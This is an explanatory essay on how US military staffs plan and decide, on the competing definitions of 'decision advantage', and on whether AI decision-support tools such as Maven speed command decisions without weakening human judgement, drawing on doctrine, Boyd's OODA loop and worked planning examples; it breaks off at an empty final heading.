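# Decision advantage in US military planning, and whether AI can speed command decisions without weakening human judgement

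## How do US commanders and their staffs reach a decision?

US military leaders use "decision advantage" to mean the ability to understand a situation, decide and act better or sooner than an opponent. They increasingly expect artificial intelligence (AI) to provide it, largely by speeding up the work a headquarters does before it issues an order. That work follows a settled process much older than the software. The commander has the authority to decide and is responsible for the decision. The officers around the commander, called the staff, gather the information, work out the options and write the orders.

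### One mission, two planning methods

A US headquarters that combines several services follows the joint planning process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* (December 2020) defines joint planning as working out how to use military capabilities in time and space to achieve objectives within an acceptable level of risk. The Army has its own version, the military decision-making process (MDMP). The Army defines it, in text reprinted by the commercial handbook publisher The Lightning Press, as an "iterative planning methodology" for understanding the situation and mission, developing a course of action (one possible way of carrying out the mission) and producing a plan or order.

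The U.S. Army sets out the military decision-making process (MDMP) in Field Manual 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production*, which is dated 16 May 2022 and has since been amended. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a January 2026 Army paper on large-scale combat, still describes the MDMP as the primary planning process for the staff of a division, a force of ten thousand soldiers or more.

Both methods have seven steps, with nearly the same names. Suppose an invading army has cut off a town in an allied country. The only road from the port to the town crosses a river on a bridge the enemy holds. A joint headquarters has to open the road, using ships to bring supplies, aircraft to protect them and soldiers to clear the way. It gives an Army brigade of about four thousand soldiers the task of seizing the bridge. The table follows the brigade's planning; the joint staff does the same kind of work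 on a larger scale.

| Joint step | Army step | What the staff prepares | What the commander decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning initiation | Receipt of mission | The order from above, maps, unit strengths, a timeline | Initial guidance, and how much time planning may take |
| 2. Mission analysis | Mission analysis | Where the river is narrow enough to cross, who guards the bridge, what nobody yet knows | The final wording of the mission, and the intent: an intact bridge with supply trucks crossing it |
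| 3. Course of action development | The same | Two or three ways to do it, such as a drive up the road or a night crossing upstream | Which of them deserve more work |
| 4. Course of action analysis and wargaming | Course of action analysis | A play-through of each option against the enemy's likely moves | How much risk is acceptable |
| 5. Course of action comparison | The same | The options side by side, with a recommendation | Whether speed, losses or the state of the bridge should weigh most |
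| 6. Course of action approval | The same | A briefing | The choice, which may be to change the recommended option or reject them all |
| 7. Plan or order development | Orders production | The written order, with its annexes and map overlays | Approval of the order |

Intent, in the second row, is the commander's short statement of the operation's purpose and how things should stand when it ends. The Joint Chiefs of Staff formally divide military risk into risk to the mission, which is the chance and consequences of missing the objective, and risk to the force, which is the chance and consequences of failing to preserve enough of it. A night crossing might save the bridge but lose many soldiers, while a week of shelling might spare the brigade but wreck the bridge. Staff officers can estimate both risks, but they have no authority to decide which loss the brigade should accept.

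At the joint level, the President or the Secretary of Defense often makes the choice. The heads of the combatant commands, the large US commands that each cover a region or a function, give them options, with each option's expected costs (including casualties), timeline, required forces and probability of success. Staffs may also have to repeat earlier steps. For example, if the wargame shows that a bridge cannot carry tanks, the staff goes back to mission analysis.

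"Commanders own the planning process", the Joint Chiefs write, and must take part in it continuously. Practice is less consistent, according to *Planning* by Pitts (2025), a retired Army colonel who coached units in exercises, several of them at Hohenfels in Germany. Doctrine requires commanders to give guidance when the order arrives, then refine it after mission analysis and again before the order becomes final. Pitts writes that not all of them do, and that many are absent from planning although they are the most experienced people in the unit. The wargame tends to happen late at night, when tired officers answer "no change" to each turn. Gaps in the plan show up later, such as when the mortars run out of ammunition because nobody planned when the next load should move.

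One of Pitts's cases suggests that faster planning does not by itself produce better plans. An airborne battalion had written its order for seizing an airfield weeks ahead. The order covered the parachute drop in detail, but after that it showed only a route to the airfield, which was circled. After the exercise, Pitts asked the commander and staff to draw the plan they wished they had used, starting with the commander's guidance, and in 15 minutes they had a much better one. They had the benefit of hindsight, and this is one coach's recollection, but the battalion had originally had enough time and had not paid enough attention to the right questions. The U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, a handbook meant to reverse poor results in exercises, likewise states that the method's success depends on the commander's involvement and the staff's mastery of it.

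### Why hours at the top matter at the bottom

A headquarters should use no more than one third of the available time for its own planning. The Marine Corps Association's *BAMCIS Troop Leading Steps* calls for giving the other two thirds to subordinate leaders so they can prepare and issue their own orders.

If the brigade has 72 hours until it must attack the bridge, it keeps 24 and passes on 48. Each battalion below it keeps 16 and passes on 32. Each company keeps about 11, which leaves its platoons, the groups of about forty who will cross the river, about 21 hours to plan, rehearse and sleep. In general, after *n* levels of headquarters have each kept a third of the time they received, (2/3)ⁿ of the original time remains.

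If the brigade staff overruns and takes 36 hours, the platoons get 16 hours, provided the battalions and companies still follow the rule. If those headquarters cannot plan any faster than before, the platoons get about 9. A brigade that finished in 12 hours would leave them nearly 27 if it passed down the time it saved, but it might not. Pitts observes that staffs with more time add more detail, often needlessly, until the plan becomes too rigid to change.

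The sum somewhat overstates the damage, because lower units need not wait for the finished order. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects experience from operations and exercises, describes three warning orders sent during planning. Headquarters sends the first as soon as it receives the mission, giving the type, time and place of the operation. It sends the second after mission analysis and the third after the commander's decision. A battalion told on the first evening that it will cross a river can start looking for boats. The cover of the 1997 manual, the U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, already showed these orders branching off between the seven steps.

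Even so, staffs often fail to follow the rule. The staffs Pitts observed had usually just formed and were going through the MDMP for the first or second time, and their slowness "consistently denied" subordinates their two thirds of the time. He also doubts that staffs follow the Army's suggested split of planning time, which gives 30 per cent to mission analysis and 20 per cent to developing courses of action. With the brigade's 24 hours, that would be about seven hours and five hours respectively.

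Small units have found ways around the problem that need no software. The U.S. Army's *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* describes how a company commander can name a practised "play", so that platoon leaders immediately have an initial plan and know what to rehearse. An opinion piece in Soldier Systems Daily, a trade blog, argues that junior commanders do not need AI to choose a firing position, but would benefit if it kept repetitive planning tasks from taking up time they owe their platoons.

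### Mission command

Even a good order will not cover everything the platoon at the river meets. The Army therefore uses mission command, in which commanders state their intent and leave subordinates to decide how to achieve it. The Army's current doctrine, *Mission Command* (Army Doctrine Publication 6-0, 31 July 2019), describes this as an approach to command and control, which the Army defines as a properly designated commander's exercise of authority and direction over the forces under him.

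The idea came from Prussia, where reformers realized after Napoleon's victory at Jena that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The German army wrote the resulting practice, *Auftragstaktik*, into its drill regulations in 1888. A superior gave a subordinate a clear goal, resources and a time limit, and left him to plan the rest. The subordinate was to act on what he saw, even against earlier instructions. The same principle appears in an American field regulation of 1905: "An order should not trespass on the province of the subordinate."

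Speed is one reason to delegate decisions. The U.S. Army holds that its forces must make and carry out effective decisions faster than the enemy, and a company commander who need not ask permission decides quickly. Delegation is demanding, because it requires competent subordinates, mutual trust and a shared understanding of the situation. A commander's intent alone also gives too little detail to coordinate several units. Pitts watched a British battle group attack on an order made up entirely of intent. Its two tank companies advanced boldly on a wide front but at different times, and the enemy destroyed them one after the other.

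Army officers also distinguish the art of command from the science of control, a phrase from an older edition of the same publication, which circulates online as *ADP 6-0 Mission Command (With No Changes)*. Control covers what a staff can measure and regulate, such as how long the brigade needs to reach the river or how much fuel it will burn, while command covers the use of authority and judgement, such as deciding whether to send a tired battalion tonight or a rested one tomorrow. The 2019 edition combines the two as "the art and science of command and control", which is arguably more realistic because choosing what to measure also takes judgement.

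### Targeting and the kill chain

Once an operation is under way, commanders and their staffs use a second, shorter cycle to choose what to strike. The Army's version has four steps: decide, detect, deliver and assess. The Army's Mission Command Training Program (MCTP) includes the cycle in its key observations for 2024, and Small Wars Journal cites the manual for it, Field Manual 3-60, *Army Targeting*, with the date 11 August 2023. At the bridge, "decide" means determining before the attack that enemy guns within range of the river are the most important targets, and specifying who may order a strike on them. "Detect" means searching for the guns by drone, radar or patrol. "Deliver" is the strike, and "assess" means checking whether it worked and whether the guns need hitting again.

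The kill chain applies a similar process to a single target. In the usual joint wording, forces find the target, fix its position, track it, "target" it (choose a weapon and obtain approval), engage it and assess the result. The slowest step limits the speed of the whole chain, so a sensor that finds guns in seconds does little to speed up the attack if approval takes an hour.

The time available to approve a target depends on when it is identified. In US doctrine, deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about in advance. If the brigade knows on Monday where a gun battery is, its staff has until the attack to confirm the position, estimate the harm to nearby civilians, take legal advice and choose a weapon. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear, or that forces identify, too late to include in the plan. A rocket launcher that drives out of a barn may be gone in ten minutes.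 The legal duties are the same, but the people carrying them out have minutes for checks that would otherwise take hours or days, and they rely more on criteria the commander approved beforehand.

The forces that detect a target, approve a strike and carry it out may belong to different services. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's effort, begun in 2019, to connect the services with one another and with allies. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes CJADC2 as a way of using data and analytics to make and communicate better decisions in battle, rather than a system. In an example from Stars and Stripes (2025), the newspaper of the US forces, a ship or jet detects a target and passes the data on for rapid analysis, and ground forces then strike. GAO found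 in April 2025 that the services were pursuing projects "largely in isolation and without clear goals", with no comprehensive framework to guide investment or measure progress. It warned that capability would probably arrive much more slowly, "if at all", and recommended that the Pentagon build such a framework. Some parts already existed, including a prototype in the Pacific command that provides a shared targeting picture. In July 2025 the DoD Inspector General (2025) reported progress in sharing information with partner nations, but found that the Air Force had no clearly defined standard for when its part of the architecture would be ready for a first release.

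### Advisers, weapons and two kinds of AI

AI can be used in this process to support decisions or as part of a weapon. A decision-support system sorts information or proposes options and leaves the formal decision to a person. One example is the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI-enabled software for battlefield awareness and targeting. An autonomous weapon, as the Pentagon's directive on the subject defines it, can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The same recognition program could mark a launcher on a screen for an officer who then orders the strike, or it could be part of an autonomous weapon, such as a drone that dives on whatever it recognises. Legal and ethical arguments about autonomous weapons do not apply unchanged to decision support, where a person must still approve the action, though the value of that approval depends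 on the time and information that person has.

The underlying models differ as well. Computer vision software learns from labelled images to locate and classify objects, so it works mostly at the "detect" end. It draws a box round a shape in drone footage and labels it, often with a confidence score. A large language model learns from text and produces text, so it fits most naturally into the seven planning steps, where it can summarise the order from higher headquarters, draft a course of action or fill in an annex. Computer vision can mistake a bus for a launcher, but an analyst can check the label against the image. A language model can write a fluent paragraph about the enemy's likely plan with no evidence behind it, and an officer has to go back to the reports to find that out, which uses up some of the time the draft saved.

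## What does "decision advantage" mean?

"Decision advantage" has no single official meaning. Writers on intelligence who used the phrase in 2015 meant that a leader knew more than an opponent. Army generals who took up a similar phrase in 2021 meant that a commander could sense, decide and act faster than the enemy. Pentagon officials have since widened it to cover supply and office work, and in 2026 they cited it as a reason to spread AI through the force. These differences matter because a tool that helps a force meet one definition may not help it meet another.

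### From better intelligence to faster decisions

In a 2015 article in a journal of US intelligence studies, John MacGaffin and Peter Oleson wrote that good intelligence can give a decision advantage by informing decision-makers better and helping them understand more aspects of an issue. They thought this could matter most when the opponent lacked the same insight. Price, who teaches at the Air Force's staff college for mid-career officers, collects the rival definitions in *Decision Advantage and Initiative* (2024) and sees many strengths in this one.

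In MacGaffin and Oleson's 2015 usage, decision advantage does not depend on speed. Suppose the brigade that has to seize the bridge learns on Monday that the enemy will reinforce the bridge on Thursday, and the enemy does not know that its plan has leaked. The brigade now has a decision advantage, and its commander could take until Tuesday night to decide and still benefit from it.

The Army's version, "decision dominance", added the need to act faster than the enemy. General James McConville, then the Army's Chief of Staff, used the term. General John Murray, who led the command responsible for designing the future Army, explained in March 2021 that it meant a commander's ability to "sense, understand, decide, act and assess faster and more effectively than any adversary", though he said the definition was still developing. Under this definition, the brigade gains little from knowing about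 the reinforcements unless it can also get soldiers across the river, and check that they hold the bridge, before the enemy adjusts.

The Army was still defining its terms at the time. Army Times (2021) reported in May that officials from several Army commands had met to agree on what a related term, "information advantage", meant and how it connected to decision dominance. Major General Neil Hersey said they had reached agreement, but doctrine did not yet define the term. A year later, the foreword to the U.S. Army's *FM 3-0* (2022), its operations manual, still described decision dominance as something for the future.

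In November 2021, the Air Force published a formal definition of decision advantage as "the product of situational understanding", together with the ability to assure and exchange information and to make and communicate decisions "by maintaining advantages in all domains" (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace). This definition leaves out speed but includes communication, which Murray's does not mention. Communication matters because even a good decision is of little use to a battalion whose radios the enemy has jammed.

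Price approves of the Air Force's emphasis on understanding over awareness. A staff that sees forty vehicles moving on a screen is aware of them, but it understands the movement only if it can tell whether they are attacking or leaving. But he doubts that any force can maintain an advantage in every domain. The definition is also partly circular, because it explains one advantage as having several others.

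### Joint doctrine and Pentagon policy

*Joint Campaigns and Operations* (Joint Publication 3-0, June 2022) describes a similar idea. In a passage that Price quotes, the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that leaders make timely decisions "at the speed required to outpace adversaries". To do this, leaders need a common intelligence picture and a shared understanding of where US forces are around the world, so that they can spot opportunities and weigh risks and opportunity costs. The Joint Chiefs call automation, responses planned in advance and mission command essential to acting quickly enough. The speed required depends on the adversary, so a US headquarters does not have to decide in ten minutes if the enemy needs a week to respond.

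The passage does not use the words "decision advantage". Price also cites the December 2020 joint planning manual, Joint Publication 5-0, but he reports no definition from either manual and starts from the Air Force's definition instead. This suggests that joint doctrine described the aim without defining the phrase, at least until early 2024. A definition may have appeared since. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home* lists a newer edition of the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, dated December 2025. The current manuals are harder for outsiders to check, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2025) let only people with a military access card open them online.

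A phrase can circulate widely in the Pentagon without entering that dictionary. In the preface to an older edition, the Department of Defense explained that doctrinal terms help commanders employ forces, whereas policy writers may need terms that clarify resources or requirements. It held policy terms to looser rules and kept more than 25,000 of them in a separate, restricted repository, about ten times the number of doctrinal terms in the dictionary. "Decision advantage" has mostly been used like a policy term, more to explain why the Pentagon wants to buy something than to guide staff officers in their work.

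The fullest official account is indeed in a policy document. In the Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023), officials call decision advantage "a competitive condition" and list five outcomes that characterise it:

- battlespace awareness and understanding, such as knowing who guards the bridge and what they intend;
- adaptive force planning and application, such as moving the crossing upstream when the enemy shifts;
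- "fast, precise, and resilient kill chains";
- resilient sustainment support, so that ammunition still arrives after the enemy has hit a depot;
- efficient enterprise business operations, which take in the Pentagon's ordinary office work.

The officials include the last item because, in their view, decision advantage in war depends on hundreds or thousands of decisions that staff and programme offices make far from the front. A clerk who orders the wrong bridging equipment, for example, can ruin a river crossing months later. But on this view, almost any improvement in administration counts as decision advantage. The officials also do not say how much weight to give each of the five outcomes, none of which is the quality of a commander's decision itself.

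| Definition or description | Knowledge | Speed | Quality | Action | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacGaffin and Oleson, 2015 | Better informed, with more aspects understood | Absent | Follows from better information | Absent | Can matter most if the opponent lacks the insight |
| Murray, 2021 ("decision dominance") | Sense and understand | "Faster" | "More effectively" | Act and assess | "Any adversary" |
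| Air Force, 2021 | Situational understanding, exchange of information | Absent | Absent | Make and communicate decisions | Implied by "advantages" |
| Joint Publication 3-0, 2022 | Common intelligence picture | Enough to outpace adversaries | Weighing of risks and costs | Automation, planned responses, mission command | Adversaries |
| Department of Defense, 2023 | Awareness and understanding | Fast kill chains | Precise kill chains, adaptive planning | Strikes, supply and business | Implied by "competitive" |

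### How officials used the phrase in 2026

In a memo of 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg cited decision advantage as the reason for ordering the Pentagon to turn the Maven Smart System into a permanently funded programme. According to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), he wrote that the Pentagon had to invest in AI across the force "to maintain our data-driven decision advantage". He wanted Maven to become a system that "reliably delivers decision advantage across all domains".

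Two of Feinberg's verbs imply claims that he would need to support. "Maintain" implies that the United States already has the advantage, although only four years earlier the Army had described decision dominance as still in the future. "Delivers" implies that software can supply the advantage, whereas every definition in the table involves people who understand, decide or act. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reported that Feinberg expected the programme's new status to bring "rigorous testing and evaluation standards". Such tests can establish that Maven works as designed, but whether commanders who use it out-decide an enemy is a separate question.

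The Air Force was just as confident in April, when it published its data and AI strategies and promised "decisive decision advantage over near-peer adversaries", in the words of the U.S. Space Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF Data Strategy* still lists the Pentagon's 2023 strategy as guidance while a replacement is pending, so that strategy's broad definition, with its five outcomes, remains in effect.

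The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) announced a new AI strategy in July, with Acting Secretary Hung Cao promising "faster, better decisions". Recent fighting shaped his thinking. DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) reported that Cao wrote that naval forces had defeated hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its proxies that year and were having to adapt at a pace without recent precedent. The strategy's main metric is the mean time to effect, which The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes as the time from the capture of new data to a concrete military response or adaptation.

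The Navy divides that time into five stages, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Sensors and weapons collect data, networks carry it to where people can process it, someone decides how to classify it and who may see it, analysts and engineers work on it, and the fleet tests and uses the result. What the fleet learns then goes back into the first stage. Because each stage depends on the one before, the Navy can use the cycle to find where work gets stuck.

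Suppose a destroyer's software fails to recognise a new type of drone. It takes one hour to record the encounter, 20 to get the data ashore, 72 to clear its classification, 30 to write a software fix, and 45 to test and install the fix. The time to effect is 168 hours, or one week. An AI model that halves the time engineers spend writing the fix saves 15 hours, about 9 per cent of the total. Halving the classification time saves 36 hours, about 21 per cent. These invented figures illustrate why the Navy wants an automated classification tool by early 2027 as well as better models.

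The metric has several gaps as a measure of decision advantage. The commander's decision takes up only a small part of the cycle, and in the destroyer's case there may be no such decision. A faulty fix that arrives quickly would improve the average. Data that never leads to an effect has no end time, so it might drop out of the calculation, although it could represent the worst failures. The metric also leaves out the enemy's time. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*, Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, speaks of measuring against "the previous baseline", meaning the Navy's own past performance. The strategy's central claim, however, is that the force that learns and adapts faster than its enemy will dominate over a long war.

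### A condition or a process?

Military planners disagree about whether decision advantage is a state a force is in or a method it follows. Price describes the first view, in which the advantage is a blend of understanding and technology that enables a decision. Planners who hold the second view argue that this state means nothing without concrete steps for turning understanding into plans and action.

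Price's example of such a method is the decision-support matrix, in which officers list the decisions a commander may face, the information that would trigger each one, the risks and the response. For the brigade, one line might be that if drones see tanks on the northern road before midnight, the crossing moves upstream. Price's college has taught students to build these matrices by hand, which takes a lot of staff work but lets a commander decide faster when the moment comes. He expects software to collect the information and present the matrix automatically, using the framework the staff designed.

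Price concludes that a full definition has to include both condition and process, and this seems right. A good process alone doesn't show that a force has an advantage, since the enemy's process may be equally good. A force that has the condition without the process may have reached it by luck and would not know how to do so again.

### Speed, quality and the enemy's decisions

Murray used both "faster" and "more effectively" without saying which should take priority when they conflict, as they often do. The brigade could order the crossing now, or wait two hours for a patrol to report whether the far bank is mined. The same question arose in 2021, when officials at US Northern Command, which defends North America, described their AI experiments. They promised "good, fast decisions", but an officer who had led the development work said "the human now can have more time and more options".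 The same software can allow either. If it detects an enemy column ten hours earlier, the commander can act ten hours sooner or spend some of those hours thinking, and only the second choice gives more time for human judgement.

The Navy has favoured speed. Cao calls it "the decisive variable" in the foreword that MeriTalk quotes, and his strategy adopts the view, from the Pentagon's wider AI strategy of January 2026, that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". In July 2026, Military Times reported more doubt among veterans. It said Pentagon officials want to make informed decisions "quicker and more accurately than an adversary". John Spencer, a retired Army officer who heads the Urban Warfare Institute, responded that speed alone is not enough and that a unit's cohesion matters most. He was giving a professional opinion and offered no data on how cohesive units with slower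 staffs have fared.

A force can also gain the advantage by making the enemy's decisions worse. A 2018 Army pamphlet on future operations never used the phrase "decision advantage", but it told soldiers to attack the enemy's reconnaissance and use deception to create uncertainty. Price reads it as an attempt to win chiefly by attacking the enemy's thinking, rather than by improving the Army's own decision process. The brigade might gain more time by placing inflatable tanks ten miles downstream than by using any planning software. The Air Force's definition concerns only what its own side can do.

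Opponents can use the same methods. Price writes that Russia tries to inject ambiguity into an enemy's decisions and that China tries to deny an enemy key information and cause paralysis. If a US headquarters relies on a shared digital picture, its lead therefore depends partly on whether the enemy can jam or falsify that picture.

### No advantage until someone acts

Price's main criticism of all the official wordings is that a decision by itself provides no advantage. He argues that the advantage comes from the action that follows, if that action seizes the initiative. He defines initiative as the driving power of a timely decision and action, which leaves one side free to manoeuvre and limits what the other can do. A chess player who has to answer a threat instead of making the move she wanted has lost the initiative. Two opponents cannot have it at once, though neither may have it, and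 a commander can wrongly believe that he does.

He therefore says a force has decision advantage when it gets and recognises the right information at the right time, makes a timely decision, and turns it into action, so that it seizes or keeps the initiative. If the brigade discovers the planned reinforcement and picks the ideal crossing point but cannot find enough boats, it does not have decision advantage by this definition.

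Price's standard corrects a real weakness, because it stops staffs from congratulating themselves on an excellent decision that is never carried out at the river. But it also makes the assessment of a decision depend on things that have little to do with deciding, such as boats, weather and the courage of the platoons. Price concedes that even perfectly executed operations may fail when the strategy is wrong, and he suggests that this happened in Afghanistan. Sometimes the best decision is to wait, and the benefit may be that the enemy never attacks.

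Price also offers a lighter revision of the Air Force's text, in which forces make and communicate decisions "to seize or retain the advantage in key domains". This drops the unrealistic demand for an advantage everywhere. Price says the revision would tie decisions more firmly to initiative, though it does not use that word.

### Neighbouring terms

A force has the initiative when it is making its opponent react. Information advantage, as Price defines it, comes before any decision and means having access to the right information and recognising its importance. A force could have excellent information and waste it, or seize the initiative with a lucky guess. If decision advantage means anything separate, it lies between the two and describes how well a force turns what it knows into a choice.

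Army writers have not distinguished the terms in this way. In an early account, The Lightning Press described information advantage as a means to decision dominance. In later Army wording, which appears in The Lightning Press' *Information Advantage*, a force has an information advantage when it "holds the initiative" in understanding, decision-making and the behaviour of relevant actors. That definition includes most of what others mean by decision advantage.

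"Decision superiority" is even vaguer. Air Combat Command, which trains and equips US combat air forces, used the term on a 2020 chart of the plan to connect the services. The mission on the chart was to blunt an enemy advance with "overwhelming decision superiority". "Superiority" suggests a larger lead than "advantage", but Price notes that the chart did not define the underlying idea.

### How would a force know that it had it?

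Decision advantage is relative to an enemy, so a force cannot establish that it has one by timing only itself. Suppose a brigade cuts the time between new information and new orders from 20 hours to 12, while the enemy cuts its own from 18 hours to 8. The brigade now takes 40 per cent less time than before, but it has gone from two hours behind the enemy to four. Umpires can time both sides from the same event in an exercise, but in war the enemy's time has to be worked out from intercepted messages, prisoners or captured records, often long after it would have been useful.

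Evaluators would also have to judge the decision apart from its result, because the result doesn't reliably show whether the plan was sound. One way is for umpires to record how far the commander's understanding differed from the actual situation when the order went out. Jon Macaskill, a retired Navy SEAL commander, told Military Times that the two can diverge within minutes. Experienced officers could then rate each decision without knowing how the fight ended or which side had used AI. To credit the software with any improvement, evaluators would need to compare similar staffs facing similar problems with and without it.

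MacGaffin and Oleson's usage would be easy to test in such an exercise, because umpires could ask both commanders the same questions about the situation and score the answers. Umpires could also test parts of the Air Force's definition, such as whether a headquarters can still pass orders under jamming, but the definition sets no threshold at which the parts add up to an advantage. Similarly, each of the Pentagon's five outcomes could have its own indicator, but officials have no rule for combining the results when, for example, a strike is faster but a supply convoy is late. GAO found that CJADC2 also lacked a standard of measurement.

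Under Price's definition, umpires would look for signs that the enemy had to abandon its plan and respond. They could often agree on whether this had happened, but Price treats initiative as something a side either has or lacks, so the result would not show whether a new tool had helped a little or a lot. The Navy's mean time to effect is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't account for the enemy or the quality of the decision.

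Murray's 2021 wording comes closest to a usable test because it specifies an adversary, a sequence of steps, and standards for both speed and effectiveness. Someone would still have to decide in advance how much effectiveness a commander may give up to decide an hour sooner. Testing Feinberg's claim that the United States has a decision advantage to maintain would require the same judgement, and figures for a particular opponent.

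## When does deciding faster help, and when does it hurt?

Much of the American case for fast decisions goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. Boyd described conflict as a contest between opponents who each repeatedly observe, orient, decide and act, a cycle officers call the OODA loop. Price finds the loop at the core of the plans for CJADC2 and notes that General Murray's definition of decision dominance is very close to it. But speed was only one part of Boyd's theory, and he distrusted attempts to fix command problems with more equipment.

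### The loop and the argument for speed

Boyd explained the loop in *Organic Design for Command and Control*, a briefing whose last printed version dates from May 1987. At the bridge, the brigade observes when a drone films trucks leaving the far bank. It orients when the staff works out whether the enemy is retreating or, say, only fetching ammunition. The commander decides to cross tonight, and the brigade acts by launching its boats. The crossing changes the situation, so both sides have to observe again.

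The usual argument for speed runs as follows:

1. A battlefield keeps changing, so a decision loses value as the information behind it gets older.
2. Each side has to observe, orient, decide and act before it can respond to a change.
3. The side that does this sooner acts while its information is still good, and it changes the situation again before the enemy has finished responding.
4. The enemy therefore keeps acting on an outdated picture and falls further behind.
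5. AI shortens the time a headquarters needs to go round the loop.
6. AI therefore gives an advantage to the side that uses it.

Deciding faster clearly helps in some cases. Suppose enemy guns move every three hours, and a drone spots them each time they settle. A brigade that needs four hours to approve and fire a strike will always hit an empty field. If it needs only two hours, it will hit the guns. Cutting the time again to one hour would spare the brigade some shelling, but would help much less than the first cut.

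However, this argument depends on the faster side having understood what it sees and being able to coordinate what it does. If the staff has mistaken a decoy for a gun battery, deciding faster only means wasting shells on the decoy sooner.

### What the popular version leaves out

Boyd considered orientation the most important part of the loop. He meant the picture of the world that people form from their heritage, culture, past experience and current circumstances. This picture affects what they look for, what they decide and how they act. A staff that expects tanks to come by road will send its drones to watch the roads, and faster drone feeds will not help it find tanks in the forest.

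Boyd's later drawing of the loop makes the same point. Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* describes a sketch from June 1995 with orientation at the centre and feedback running through it. One path leads straight from orientation to action, so people who know a situation well can act without a separate decision. Most of the US services adopted only the simple four-step version. Army Major Robert Polk writes in *A Critique of the Boyd Theory* that they used it to help describe command and control, while the Marine Corps accepted the fuller theory. Boyd scholar Frans Osinga, whom Price quotes, lists the focus on speed as the first misconception about the loop.

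Boyd also thought that speed could harm the side that used it. He borrowed the idea of friction from the Prussian theorist Clausewitz, who used the word for the many things that make real war harder than war on paper. Boyd listed rapidity among the things that increase friction, along with deception and mistrust. He wrote that rapid and varied action without harmony and initiative leads to confusion and eventually to chaos. The British tank companies that Pitts watched had initiative but no harmony. Harmony without rapidity, however, makes a force rigid and predictable.

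Boyd's remedy was to put people with different skills through the same varied situations until they formed similar pictures of what was happening. They would then trust one another and could leave much unsaid, which would save time. This approach is close to mission command and takes a lot of training.

One example comes from the historian Martin van Creveld. In the June 1967 war, the Israeli general Yashayahu Gavish read the usual reports, but he also flew between his units by helicopter and listened to their radio networks. He once corrected an "entirely false" impression of the battle that was forming at a subordinate's headquarters. Gavish used his good communications to check his subordinates' understanding as well as to hurry them along.

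The popular version also leaves out much of Boyd's thinking about the opponent. Boyd wanted to act inside the enemy's loop to cause doubt, mistrust and panic until the enemy could no longer cope with events. He looked for a gap between the two sides in both time and friction, and a force can widen that gap by confusing the enemy as well as by acting faster. The force also has to stay unpredictable. A headquarters that always accepts its software's first recommendation could struggle to do this, because an enemy who learns the pattern can prepare for it.

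Boyd's doubts about equipment came from American failures, including the evacuation of Saigon and the attempt to rescue hostages from Iran. He complained that institutions responded with more sensors, computers and satellites, all tied into "one giant fully informed, fully capable" system. Price thinks he went too far, since few Americans would now willingly go to war without aircraft such as the E-3 Sentry, which gives commanders a radar picture of a large area. Some of Boyd's evidence is also weak. He supports his warning about inward-looking headquarters with Gödel's proof, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and the second law of thermodynamics. These can't establish how a military staff behaves, but his point about orientation doesn't depend on them.

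### One reserve, two directions

In a hypothetical case, a brigade commander has one battalion in reserve and must commit it north or south of a bridge within four hours. The commander now thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that north is the right choice. A reconnaissance report that is right 90 per cent of the time will arrive in two hours.

| Time needed to write the order | When the commander chooses | When the order goes out | Chance of being right |
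|---|---|---|---|
| Four hours | Now | After four hours | 60% |
| One hour, waiting for the report | After two hours | After three hours | 90% |
| One hour, acting at once | Now | After one hour | 60% |

With the slow process, the commander has to guess before the report arrives. If software cuts the writing to one hour, the commander can wait for the report or send the battalion two hours earlier on the same guess. The same tool can therefore allow more deliberation or faster action.

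The report is worth following whichever direction it indicates. If it indicates the south, the chance that the south is right rises from 40 per cent to about 86 per cent. If a battalion in the wrong place achieves nothing, acting at once is justified only when reaching the right place two hours earlier is worth more than 1.5 times as much as reaching it later. This is because the chance of choosing correctly is 0.9 with the report and 0.6 without it, and 0.9 divided by 0.6 is 1.5. Early arrival could be worth that much if the enemy is about to seize the only high ground. If the report were right only 70 per cent of the time, the threshold would fall to about 1.17, and acting at once would be much easier to defend.

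Commanders may also favor speed because of how their superiors measure them. A headquarters that counts only the time until an order goes out would record that the guess saved three hours and the informed decision saved one.

The staff might not need software. If it has enough people, it can start writing both orders now and let the commander pick one after the report arrives. Boyd quotes the eighteenth-century French officer Bourcet, who advised that a plan should have several branches. A fair trial of an AI tool would compare it with a staff that drafts both orders in advance, rather than one that writes nothing until the commander has chosen.

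### Doubts about the picture on the screen

Several veterans would question whether a commander who waits for a report will be right 90 per cent of the time. John Spencer, who regards cohesion as more important than speed, told Military Times that "the all-seeing eye is a myth". Jon Macaskill said that a person on the ground who understands the terrain and the people there is worth more than any feed. Military Times reports that Russian jamming in Ukraine disrupted communications, and small-unit leaders had to make serious decisions with plenty of information but limited guidance and little certainty. If jamming stops half of the reports that commanders wait for, the figure falls from 90 per cent to 75.

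Even a correct decision depends on a battalion that can carry out a sudden order. Spencer's cohesion, which resembles what Boyd called harmony, matters here. Macaskill worries that the military is losing experienced judgement as the post-9/11 generation retires, and he is not sure that training can replace it. Bailey Weis, a former Marine, emphasises cumulative fatigue and lack of sleep. AI might help with both if it lets staff finish orders sooner and they use the time to rest.

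Military Times offers no measurements to support these opinions, but they concern two assumptions behind the argument for speed, that commanders have an accurate picture and that their forces can respond.

### When both sides speed up

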